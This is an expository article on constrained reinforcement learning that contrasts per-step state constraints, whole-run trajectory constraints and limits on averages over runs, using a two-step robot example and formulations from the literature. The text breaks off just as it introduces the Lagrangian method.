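# Trajectory constraints and state constraints in reinforcement learning

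## Reinforcement learning, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on its surroundings, observes what happens, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that play Go and control robots, and to fine-tune language models.

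In many of these uses, the designer wants the agent to obey a rule as well as earn a high reward. For example, a robot must never enter a certain zone, or may use only a limited amount of energy per job. These rules differ in how much behaviour someone must observe to check them. They can check whether the robot is in the zone by looking at a single moment, but they need the whole run to check a total and many runs to check a limit on the average. This difference affects which behaviour a rule allows and how hard it is to train an agent that obeys it.

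### States, actions and trajectories

At each time step, the agent is in a *state* s, which describes its situation, and picks an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. The move can be random, so the *transition* probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is its battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if its battery is low, go home and recharge. If it searches on a low battery, the battery sometimes dies and a person has to rescue the robot. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

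A *policy* π is the agent's way of choosing: for every state, it gives the probability π(a | s) of each action. Training changes the policy. Running the policy once, from the start of the task to the end, produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. "Run" and "episode" mean the same thing. Chance enters a trajectory through the policy and through the environment, and its probability is the product of all the steps:

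P(τ) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

So a policy doesn't fix one trajectory. It fixes a whole distribution of them, some perhaps harmless and some not.

The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state with this property is called *Markov* and contains everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so if something the robot did earlier still matters, the state has to include it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can always meet this requirement by adding more of the past to the state, in the extreme case all of it, though storing and learning from that much history takes a lot of time and space.

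The Markov property concerns only the prediction of future states and rewards, so a Markov state may hold no record of how much damage the agent did before reaching it.

The agent's goal is a large *return*, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Often the sum is discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy gives it two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For a task of known, finite length the designer can set γ to 1 and simply add up the rewards. Since trajectories vary, what the agent maximises is the expected return, J(π), the average over all the trajectories that the policy can produce.

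### Why harm gets its own signal

Suppose c is 1 whenever the agent does something harmful and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to discourage the harm is to train the agent on r − w·c, where the fixed weight w is the amount of reward that offsets one harmful act. The can-collecting robot's reward already includes such a weight, since three cans offset one rescue. If searching turns up enough cans, the best policy on a low battery is to keep searching and let people rescue the robot. The learning hasn't failed in that case, because the policy is optimal for the rewards the designer chose.

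The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and measure harm separately. A *cost* is a non-negative number that the environment charges at a step for undesirable behaviour, and the *budget* is the limit that the designer sets on it. (In control theory, "cost" means negative reward, as Murphy notes, but in constrained reinforcement learning the two are separate signals.) OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning, illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine beforehand and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be worth the fines. With a constraint, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

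A cost budget is useful mainly because people are more likely to know an acceptable limit in advance than the right weight for a penalty. An engineer can often say how many collisions are tolerable, but hardly anyone can say how many completed trips a collision is worth. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) makes the same point about walking robots, for which a minimum speed or a maximum energy use is easier to state than a weight between the two. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the right weight cannot be worked out from the safety requirement before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

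*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that a fixed penalty can be too small or too large in practice. In one comparison, an agent trained with a penalty of 1 incurred very high costs, while one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn reward.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much harder choosing weights becomes as rules are added. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. For each rule they tried seven weights, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it. With the marker rule alone, every weight produced an agent that obeyed, and many of those agents also did the task well. With the lava rule added, only two of the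 49 combinations produced an agent that kept both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer grid might have found one that did, and Roy and colleagues grant that expert knowledge or a better search method would reduce the work. Still, each combination requires a complete training run, and every new rule multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

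Sometimes no weight on the cost gives the solution to the constrained problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper about deep learning in general, gives a small example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, on condition that sin x is at most ε, where ε is strictly between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x the limit allows, x = arcsin ε. If we instead drop the limit and minimise cos x + w·sin x, any weight w below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which uses none of what the limit allows. At w = 1 these two endpoints tie for the minimum, so no weight gives x = arcsin ε. The example depends on the shape of the curves. The same paper shows that in convex problems a correct weight does exist, provided that the usual multipliers exist, though somebody still has to find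 it.

Budgets also have smaller advantages over penalties. If someone doubles every reward in a task, a fixed penalty counts half as much relative to the reward, but a budget still sets the same limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) lists this insensitivity to reward scale among the merits of its constrained method. A penalty also keeps favoring further reductions in harm, however little harm remains. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer, and a budget can be set at that point. Budgets also help with accountability, because raising a stated limit is a visible change to the requirement, while lowering a penalty's weight can pass for routine tuning, as Ramirez and colleagues remark.

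Budgets are still not easy to choose. If the cost is an arbitrary quantity added up over a run, a limit of 25 may be as hard to interpret as a weight of 0.3. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal. To avoid this, Roy and colleagues use only costs of 0 or 1 that mark whether a behaviour occurs, so that the limit becomes a share of time, such as 1% in lava. When no particular threshold matters and there is only a mild preference for less of something, a penalty describes the problem better, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge.

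A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it misses a kind of harm, the agent can stay within budget and still be dangerous, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions will carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, but it answers only part of the objection. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to express harm in units of reward, but still has to specify what counts as harm.

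Setting a limit also does not ensure that the agent stays within it while learning. Fixed penalties do not ensure this either, which Ray and colleagues count as a second defect of penalties. They acknowledge, however, that the constrained formulation defines which finished policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a safe way to reach one.

### The general problem

A task with Markov states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards is a *Markov decision process*. Adding one or more cost functions and their limits makes it a *constrained* Markov decision process. The constrained version is now standard. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers safe reinforcement learning alongside multi-agent and hierarchical methods, and extends the usual notation to costs and constraints.

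Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in a form general enough to cover most of the field:

maximise J(π) subject to f(π) ≤ 0

J(π) is the expected return, as before. The function f takes a whole policy and returns a single number. If that number is zero or less, the policy is *feasible*, meaning that it satisfies the constraint. The agent's task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return. An infeasible policy is excluded no matter how much reward it earns, which a penalty can't guarantee.

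The most common choice of f compares the expected total cost with the budget. Write J_C(π) for the expected sum of costs, defined like the expected return but with costs in place of rewards, and d for the budget. Then

f(π) = J_C(π) − d

and f(π) ≤ 0 says that the average total cost is no more than d. The zero on the right-hand side is a convention: the budget has simply moved to the left.

Costs can have their own discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on the number of collisions. Ray and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding up costs without discounting.

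The function f does not have to be an average. It can be the probability that something bad happens during a run, minus the highest probability the designer will tolerate. It can also come from a rule about single states. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common choices that all fit the same template. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds both its objective and its constraint from arbitrary functions of the entire sequence of states and actions, which need not be sums over steps. In one instance, the robot must stay inside a safe set for the whole run with at least a given probability. In all of these versions, the kinds of safety rule differ in how f maps a policy to a number.

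### A robot with a budget of 1

The kinds of constraint differ even in a very small example. A robot has to cross a site, and each run has two steps.

In the first step, the robot is sent at random over either a wet patch, at a cost of 1, or a dry patch, at no cost, with equal probability. Both patches lead to the same junction. In the second step, the robot chooses between a shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a detour, with no reward or cost, and then the run ends.

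| Step | What happens | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet patch (probability ½) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Dry patch (probability ½) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot takes the shortcut | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Robot takes the detour | 0 | 0 |

Rewards and costs simply add up, without discounting, and the budget is 1.

The junction is a single state that does not record which patch the robot crossed. It is Markov with respect to states and rewards, because what can still happen depends only on whether the robot takes the shortcut or the detour. But a robot that sees only its current state cannot tell at the junction whether it has already incurred a cost of 1 or still has its whole budget. Its policy is therefore one number, the probability of taking the shortcut.

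The set-up leaves open whether the budget of 1 binds each step, each run or only the average over runs.

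## Constraints on states, on whole trajectories, and on the distribution of trajectories

A limit on a single step constrains a state, a limit on a whole run constrains a trajectory, and a limit on an average over runs constrains the probability distribution over trajectories.

### Definitions

A *state constraint* is a condition on the current state, or on the current state and action, that must hold at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common notation, in which a function h is zero or negative wherever the agent is safe:

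h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t

The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) places the limit on the cost of each transition, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. In one example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Checking this rule requires knowing where the glass is now, but not how it got there.

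A *trajectory constraint* uses a function g that takes the whole run τ and returns one number. The run obeys the rule if

g(τ) ≤ 0

For a budget d, g(τ) is the total cost of the run minus d. For the rule "never do B after A", g(τ) is 1 if the run contains an A with a B somewhere after it, and 0 otherwise. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example from computer security, where a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. Reading or writing alone is harmless, and so is writing first and reading later.

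A policy produces many runs, so a rule about one run has to become a rule about the policy. The strictest way is to demand that every run obey it, or more precisely that runs obey it with probability one:

P(g(τ) ≤ 0) = 1

This is an every-run constraint.

A *distribution-level constraint* applies to the whole collection of runs. If P_π is the distribution of trajectories under policy π, the constraint is F(P_π) ≤ 0, where F is a *functional*, a function that takes a function or a distribution as input. Two earlier examples of f are the limit on mean total cost (an expected-cost constraint) and the limit on the probability of a violation (a chance constraint), and both are distribution-level constraints.

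All of these constraints are conditions on the distribution of trajectories, since even an every-run constraint requires a probability to equal one. They therefore all fit the general form f(π) ≤ 0, but they differ in whether someone can judge the runs one at a time. Clarkson and Schneider make this distinction exact by treating a system as the set of its possible executions. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable executions, and a system has the property if all its executions belong to that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems. "The mean response time in each execution is under a second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all executions is under a second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because fast executions can make up for slow ones.

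So one over-budget run proves that a policy breaks an every-run budget, but no single run can prove that it breaks a limit on the average. Clarkson and Schneider point out that removing some of a system's possible executions never breaks a trace property, such as the every-run budget, but can break a hyperproperty, such as the limit on the average. Suppose the robot at the junction chooses its route by flipping a coin, and an engineer then fixes the choice to the shortcut. Every remaining run was already possible, but the mean cost rises from 1 to 1.5.

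### The robot example solved

Let x be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut after the dry patch, and y the probability that it takes the shortcut after the wet patch. It crosses each patch half the time, so

mean reward = (x + y)/2

mean cost = ½ + (x + y)/2

share of runs over budget = y/2

The last line holds because only runs with the wet patch followed by the shortcut have a cost above 1, and their cost is 2. For a robot that sees only the junction, x = y.

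| Policy | Mean reward | Mean cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Shortcut after dry, and half the time after wet | 0.75 | 1.25 | 25% |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| Shortcut only after dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Always take the detour | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

If the budget of 1 applies to the mean cost, it allows every policy with x + y ≤ 1, including those in the bottom three rows. The best possible reward is then 0.5. Taking the shortcut only after the dry patch earns this, and so does the coin flip, although the coin flip exceeds the budget in a quarter of its runs. Taking the shortcut only after the *wet* patch also earns 0.5 at a mean cost of 1, with half the runs costing 2 and the other half costing nothing, so a constraint on the mean doesn't distinguish the worst time to take the shortcut from the best.

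If the budget applies to every run, y must be 0, which leaves the bottom two rows. The best reward is again 0.5, but the robot must remember which patch it crossed. Without that memory, x = y = 0, so the robot always takes the detour and earns nothing. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves a general version of this for budgets that must hold at every moment of a run. A policy without a record of past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. The paper also shows that the best policy under a limit on the mean cost, or on the chance of a violation, can exceed such a budget by any amount.

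A chance constraint that lets 25% of runs go over budget requires only y ≤ ½. It excludes the policy of always taking the shortcut and admits the other four in the table. The best of those four is the second row, with a reward of 0.75. Neither this constraint nor the limit on the mean implies the other. The limit on the mean excludes the second-row policy, whose mean cost is 1.25, but admits the policy of taking the shortcut only after the wet patch, which the chance constraint excludes.

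A limit on each step can't replace the budget. With a limit of 1 per step, every policy passes, including those with runs that cost 2, because no single step costs more than 1. With a limit of 0, no policy passes, because the wet patch costs 1 and the robot doesn't choose its patch. Limits between 0 and 1 have the same effect as 0, since every cost here is 0 or 1. Giving the two steps different limits doesn't help either. The first step's limit must be at least 1 for any policy to pass. If the second step's limit is also 1, totals of 2 are possible. If it is lower, the robot is never allowed to take the shortcut, even after a dry patch with the whole budget left.

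### Where state and trajectory constraints overlap

"Every state is safe at every step" is itself a statement about a whole run. One way to write it is to let g(τ) be the largest value of h(sₜ) anywhere in the run, which is zero or less only if every value is. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) instead uses a product over the steps. If φ(s, a) is 1 for a safe state and action and 0 for an unsafe one, then

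C(τ) = 1 − φ(s₀, a₀) · φ(s₁, a₁) · φ(s₂, a₂) · …

A single unsafe step makes the product zero and C(τ) equal to 1. That paper correctly calls this a trajectory-level safety constraint, though the rule is about individual steps.

So every state constraint is also a condition on trajectories, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a rule is a state constraint, any possible run made only of steps from runs that obey the rule must obey it too, because each of those steps has already passed. The robot's budget fails this test. Crossing the wet patch and then taking the detour costs 1, as does crossing the dry patch and then taking the shortcut, so both runs obey the budget. But crossing the wet patch and then taking the shortcut costs 2, which breaks the budget. The term "trajectory constraint" is most useful for rules like this one, which no list of forbidden steps can express.

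Whether a constraint applies to states or to whole trajectories also depends on what the state contains. The budget depends on history only when the state leaves out the money already spent. If the junction state included that amount, "never take the shortcut with nothing left" would be an ordinary state constraint.

A rule about single states can make the best action depend on history if the designer tolerates some violations. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) considers a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set, and notes that the problem is non-Markov because the product over steps depends on the full trajectory. Suppose a run counts as a failure once a robot enters a forbidden zone. Later entries don't change that, so a reward-maximising robot may behave recklessly after the first one. Its best action therefore depends on whether it has already entered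 the zone. This dependence doesn't arise when the rule allows no violations, because a robot that follows the rule never enters the zone.

### Sums and other functions of a run

Trajectory functions are *additive* if they are a sum of separate charges for each step. Total cost, total energy use and the number of visits to a zone are all additive. Many natural rules aren't:

- **A maximum.** The highest force that a robot arm applies during a run is one number, and a second push at the same force doesn't change it.
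- **A moving average.** A rule might limit the average cost over any ten consecutive steps. Ten costly steps in a row can break it where the same ten spread over the run would not.
- **An order of events.** An undiscounted sum of fixed charges is the same for A then B as for B then A, so it cannot express the rule about reading files and writing to the network.

Additive functions are much easier to work with because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The mean total cost therefore depends only on the average cost at each step, not on which steps occurred together in the same run.

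That convenience loses information. The coin flip and the policy of taking the shortcut only after the dry patch both have a mean cost of 0.5 at each of the two steps. The two policies also match in how often they take each action in each state, so a limit on the mean of a sum cannot separate them, whatever costs are assigned to the steps. The mean of the highest step cost in a run does separate them. It is 0.75 under the coin flip, because a quarter of runs cost nothing, and 1 when the robot takes the shortcut only after the dry patch, because every run then contains exactly one costly step.

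Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the separate cost limits on each step of a run with a single limit on the run's highest cost. If the highest cost stays below the limit, all the others do too. A run of a thousand steps therefore needs one constraint instead of a thousand.

Designers can't express some rules as numbers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) argues that a sum of step costs may fail to describe safety when the state leaves out something relevant. It instead uses a model that predicts whether a trajectory is safe.

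### Two meanings of "trajectory-based"

Research papers often contrast "trajectory-based" or "trajectory-level" safety with safety at each state, but they use these terms in different ways. In some papers, the terms refer to a limit on the total cost of a run, averaged over runs. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "trajectory-based" for the constraints of a constrained Markov decision process, and argues that it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over particular states and actions. *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (2019) likewise uses "trajectory-based safety" for limits on cumulative cost. The method in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) satisfies its "trajectory-level constraints" in expectation.

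In the other usage, each run is judged safe or unsafe on its own. The learned model that labels whole trajectories belongs here, and so does the product of safe steps. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also uses the term "trajectory-level safety", but for a constraint on the distribution of runs. It counts a run as a violation if its cumulative cost passes a threshold, and limits the probability of such runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the term even more broadly, for its whole class of constraints, which includes limits on both average totals and probabilities of violation.

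A reader who confuses the two usages may think a guarantee is much stronger than it is. If 99 out of 100 runs have zero cost and the other has a cost of 100, the average cost is 1. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* gives this kind of gap between the average and individual runs as the reason for going beyond expected cost, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) similarly criticizes average limits when the real requirement is that every state be safe. A limit on the mean still gives individual runs some protection. Since costs can't be negative, at most one run in ten can cost ten times the budget or more. That may be enough when the budget limits dropped parcels, but probably not when it limits collisions with people.

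The term "state-wise" has a similar problem. Zhao, Chen and colleagues say that state-wise constraints require full compliance at each step, but their formal definition limits the *expected* cost of each step, and their algorithm limits the expected maximum cost over a run. If a violation has a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected maximum is 0.5, up to half of all runs can contain a violation. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several authors with their paper, instead requires every transition in every run to meet the limit.

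### Seven common formulations

The table lists the seven formulations of Wachi and colleagues and the level at which each applies. In the table, c is the cost of a step, γ the discount factor for costs, d a limit on cost, dₜ a limit for step t, δ a limit on probability, and U the set of unsafe states. The indicator 𝟙(sₜ ∈ U) is 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

| Formulation | Requirement | Level |
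|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected cumulative | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Distribution |
| 2. "State constraint" | E[Σ γᵗ 𝟙(sₜ ∈ U)] ≤ d | Distribution |
| 3. Joint chance | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ | Distribution |
| 4. Expected instantaneous | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t | Distribution |
| 5. Almost-sure cumulative | P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 | Trajectory |
| 6. Almost-sure instantaneous, fixed limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 for every t | State |
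| 7. Almost-sure instantaneous, changing limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | State and time |

The name of formulation 2 is misleading. It limits the average discounted number of visits to a set of unsafe states, so it's formulation 1 with a cost of 1 for each unsafe state. An agent may enter an unsafe state in some runs as long as it does so rarely enough.

Formulation 3 uses the same unsafe states but counts runs instead of visits. Suppose that 1% of runs enter a forbidden zone and each of those stays there for ten steps. The probability of a violation is 0.01, while the mean number of unsafe steps, without discounting, is 0.1. This policy would satisfy a limit of 0.05 on the probability but exceed the same limit on the mean count. However, any policy that satisfies the limit on the mean count also satisfies the one on the probability, because every run that violates the rule has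 at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this to choose step costs so that limiting their average guarantees a given probability of safety, and notes that the limit on average cost is sufficient for the probability constraint but not equivalent to it.

Formulation 4 limits each step's average cost across runs, not its cost in every run. If the robot has a limit of 0.5 for each step, the coin flip satisfies the constraint. So does taking the shortcut only after the wet patch, even though this goes over budget half the time.

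Only formulation 5 directly limits the total of every run. Formulation 6 is a plain state constraint. Formulation 7 adds a limit that changes with time, such as a speed limit that changes during a drive. If that limit can also depend on the total the agent has accumulated so far, formulation 7 can express a limit on the total for the whole run. This is one of several conversions between formulations that the survey proves.

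Most of these distinctions disappear when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if they are zero in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. McMahan and Zhu treat avoiding dangerous states as the zero-budget case of both the expected-cost constraint and the anytime constraint. The choice of level therefore matters mainly when some harm is acceptable, because the designer then has to decide whether good runs may offset a bad one.

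### Testing the definitions on familiar rules

**A speed limit.** If the state includes the car's speed, "never drive above 100 km/h" is a state constraint, and a camera at a fixed spot checks it at one moment. Average-speed cameras check something else. According to NZTA's *How average speed safety cameras work*, a factsheet from New Zealand's transport agency, they record when a vehicle passes two points and compute

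average speed = (distance in metres × 3.6) ÷ time in seconds

On a 10-kilometre stretch, a driver who covers the first half at 120 km/h and the second at 80 km/h takes 375 seconds, averaging 96 km/h. The driver breaks the limit for two and a half minutes but still passes the average-speed check. A driver who keeps to the limit throughout always passes it, so the state constraint is stricter here. Where the limit changes along the road, the agency compares the driver's average with the highest average possible within every limit. A driver could again pass by speeding in one zone and driving slowly in another.

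**A fuel tank.** Fuel depends on the whole journey, and it has to last at every moment of it. McMahan and Zhu model the fuel burned on each road as a cost and the tank's capacity B as the budget. Their anytime constraint is

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k) = 1

Costs are conventionally non-negative, so the running total never falls and checking it at the end is enough. McMahan and Zhu represent refuelling as a negative cost, which means the total can fall. A car with a 50-litre tank that needs 60 litres to reach its first station, and then takes on 40, has a final net consumption of 20 litres. This is within budget, but the car runs out of fuel before reaching the station.

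A fixed negative cost can also credit the car with more fuel than its tank holds. If the car stops for 40 litres just after setting out with a full 50-litre tank, the sum credits it with nearly 90 litres. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by tracking the level in the tank directly. Each action subtracts what it consumes, a visit to a reload state restores the level to full capacity, and the run fails if an action needs more than is left. In one of the paper's examples, the capacity is 20 and a vehicle repeats a loop that uses 3 units and passes a reload state. Its level is 19 after every loop. A limit of 20 on total consumption would stop it before the seventh loop, even though the tank would still hold 19 units. The rule about the tank is therefore a trajectory constraint that a plain sum doesn't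 capture, though it becomes a state constraint if the state includes the fuel level.

An EU directive (2013) limits workers' radiation dose to 20 millisieverts in any single year. In special circumstances, an authority may permit up to 50 in one year, provided that the average over any five consecutive years that include it is no more than 20. If one step is one year, the ceiling of 50 limits each step, and the five-year rule limits a moving average over five steps.

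The effect of an average limit depends on which years are averaged together. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, which presents the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, also gives an average of 20 and a ceiling of 50, but over "defined periods" of five years. Suppose a worker receives 10, 10, 10, 20 and 50 in one period, then 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 in the next. Each period averages exactly 20 and no year exceeds 50, but the third to seventh years average 30, which would break the EU's sliding rule.

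Both versions apply to each worker separately, so an employer can't offset one person's excessive dose with the low doses of colleagues. A limit on the average over workers would allow this. The classification also depends on the time step. The annual dose is a single number if a step is a year, but a total over many steps if a step is a day.

Requiring a robot to end every run at its dock is a trajectory constraint that depends only on the final state. A designer may instead want the robot to be *able* to return whenever someone recalls it. If the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves and wants the return guaranteed, this is a state constraint, because the robot must stay in states from which it can always reach the dock.

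Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study the harder case of a robot that is still learning how its surroundings behave. They call a policy δ-safe if there is a return policy that brings the robot home, from wherever it is when recalled, with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for the random recall time, chance events, and uncertainty about the environment, so the requirement constrains the distribution of trajectories.

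They also give examples in which no list of safe states would work, because the same state and action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. The difference can be how often the robot takes that action in that state. Suppose each crossing of a slope carries a 10% risk of falling into an inescapable pit, and the slope is otherwise easy to leave. The robot has an 81% chance of still being able to get home after two crossings, and about 73% after three. If the designer requires 80%, two crossings of the same slope are acceptable and three are not.

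In another of their examples, a robot is certain that a way back exists but doesn't know which of two routes it is. If choosing the wrong one would strand the robot, the outing isn't safe even though a safe route exists. Their definition therefore requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities, rather than a different one for each. Under this definition, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

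## Limits on expected total cost and how policy optimisation enforces them

Deciding whether a robot has a δ-safe policy is NP-hard, but a limit on the expected total cost is much easier to handle. If there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. Here, reward and cost have the same discount factor γ. The policy may choose actions at random and use the whole history of the run. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, credits many of the main results to Eitan Altman's classic 1999 book.

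### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The expected return is an awkward function of the policy, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. It becomes simpler if one describes a policy by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return is then a weighted sum,

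J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) ÷ (1 − γ)

and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. This works because reward and cost are both additive.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy. An agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there, so each state has to satisfy a balance condition:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all previous states and actions. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, shows that any non-negative numbers satisfying these conditions are the occupancy measure of some policy. The constrained problem therefore becomes

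maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

together with the balance conditions and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0. Everything in it is linear in the unknown ρ, so it is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. It has one unknown for each pair of state and action, one balance condition for each state, and one further condition for each budget. The solution gives the policy directly:

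π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) ÷ Σ ρ(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′. In states that the agent never visits, any choice will do.

We can also use the last formula to show why the agent needs no memory. For any policy, however much of the past it uses, there is a Markov policy that takes actions in each state in the same proportions as the original policy's occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same balance conditions, which have only one solution once these proportions are fixed. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, and so the same mean reward and mean cost.

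The robot with a budget of 1 has only two steps and no discounting, so expected counts can replace discounted shares. If u is the expected number of shortcuts per run, the programme maximises u subject to ½ + u ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. The solution is u = ½, which the robot achieves by taking the shortcut with probability ½ at the junction.

With a budget, however, the agent may need to act at random. Without one, the corners of the set of possible occupancy measures are the deterministic policies, and a linear programme always has a best solution at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A budget cuts through this set and creates new corners, each a mixture of old ones. The robot's two deterministic Markov policies have mean costs of 1.5 and 0.5, and the coin flip lies where the budget cuts the line between them. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that the agent needs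 little randomness, since with M limits some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

Some designers will not accept even that much randomness. The blog post notes that random choices make a system harder to explain and to hold accountable. But deciding whether any *deterministic* policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route through a network can visit each of its N points exactly once and return to the start. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point. A deterministic policy that returns there follows a fixed loop, and its discounted total is 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if the loop has exactly N steps. An upper and a lower limit can together force the total to equal this number, so a fast test for feasible deterministic policies would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.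 The blog post also cites a result by Eugene Feinberg that feasibility is NP-hard when there are many constraints, each with its own discount factor, whereas the linear programme above relies on a single factor.

When a limit applies to the mean, the best action in a state can depend on runs that never reach that state. The blog post gives an example with a left and a right state, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a second quantity, whose mean must not be negative. Starting on the right adds 1 to both. If half of all runs start on the left, the agent can move right in all of them. If three quarters do, it can move in only a third of them, because fewer runs start on the right to offset the moves. By contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every starting state.

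A related problem affects *Bellman's principle of optimality*, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any point the agent reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that breaks this principle, and that limits on each run's own frequencies do not. For example, under a limit of 1 on the mean total cost, the robot's optimal policy is to take the shortcut only after the wet patch. But if the robot replanned at the junction and counted the cost of 1 it had already incurred, it would have to take the detour.

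### The Lagrangian method

The linear programme requires known transition probabilities and a manageable list of states. Neither is available for the simulated humanoid in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, whose state consists of 102 real numbers. The most common alternative is to turn the limit into a penalty and adjust its weight during training. It uses the *Lagrangian*

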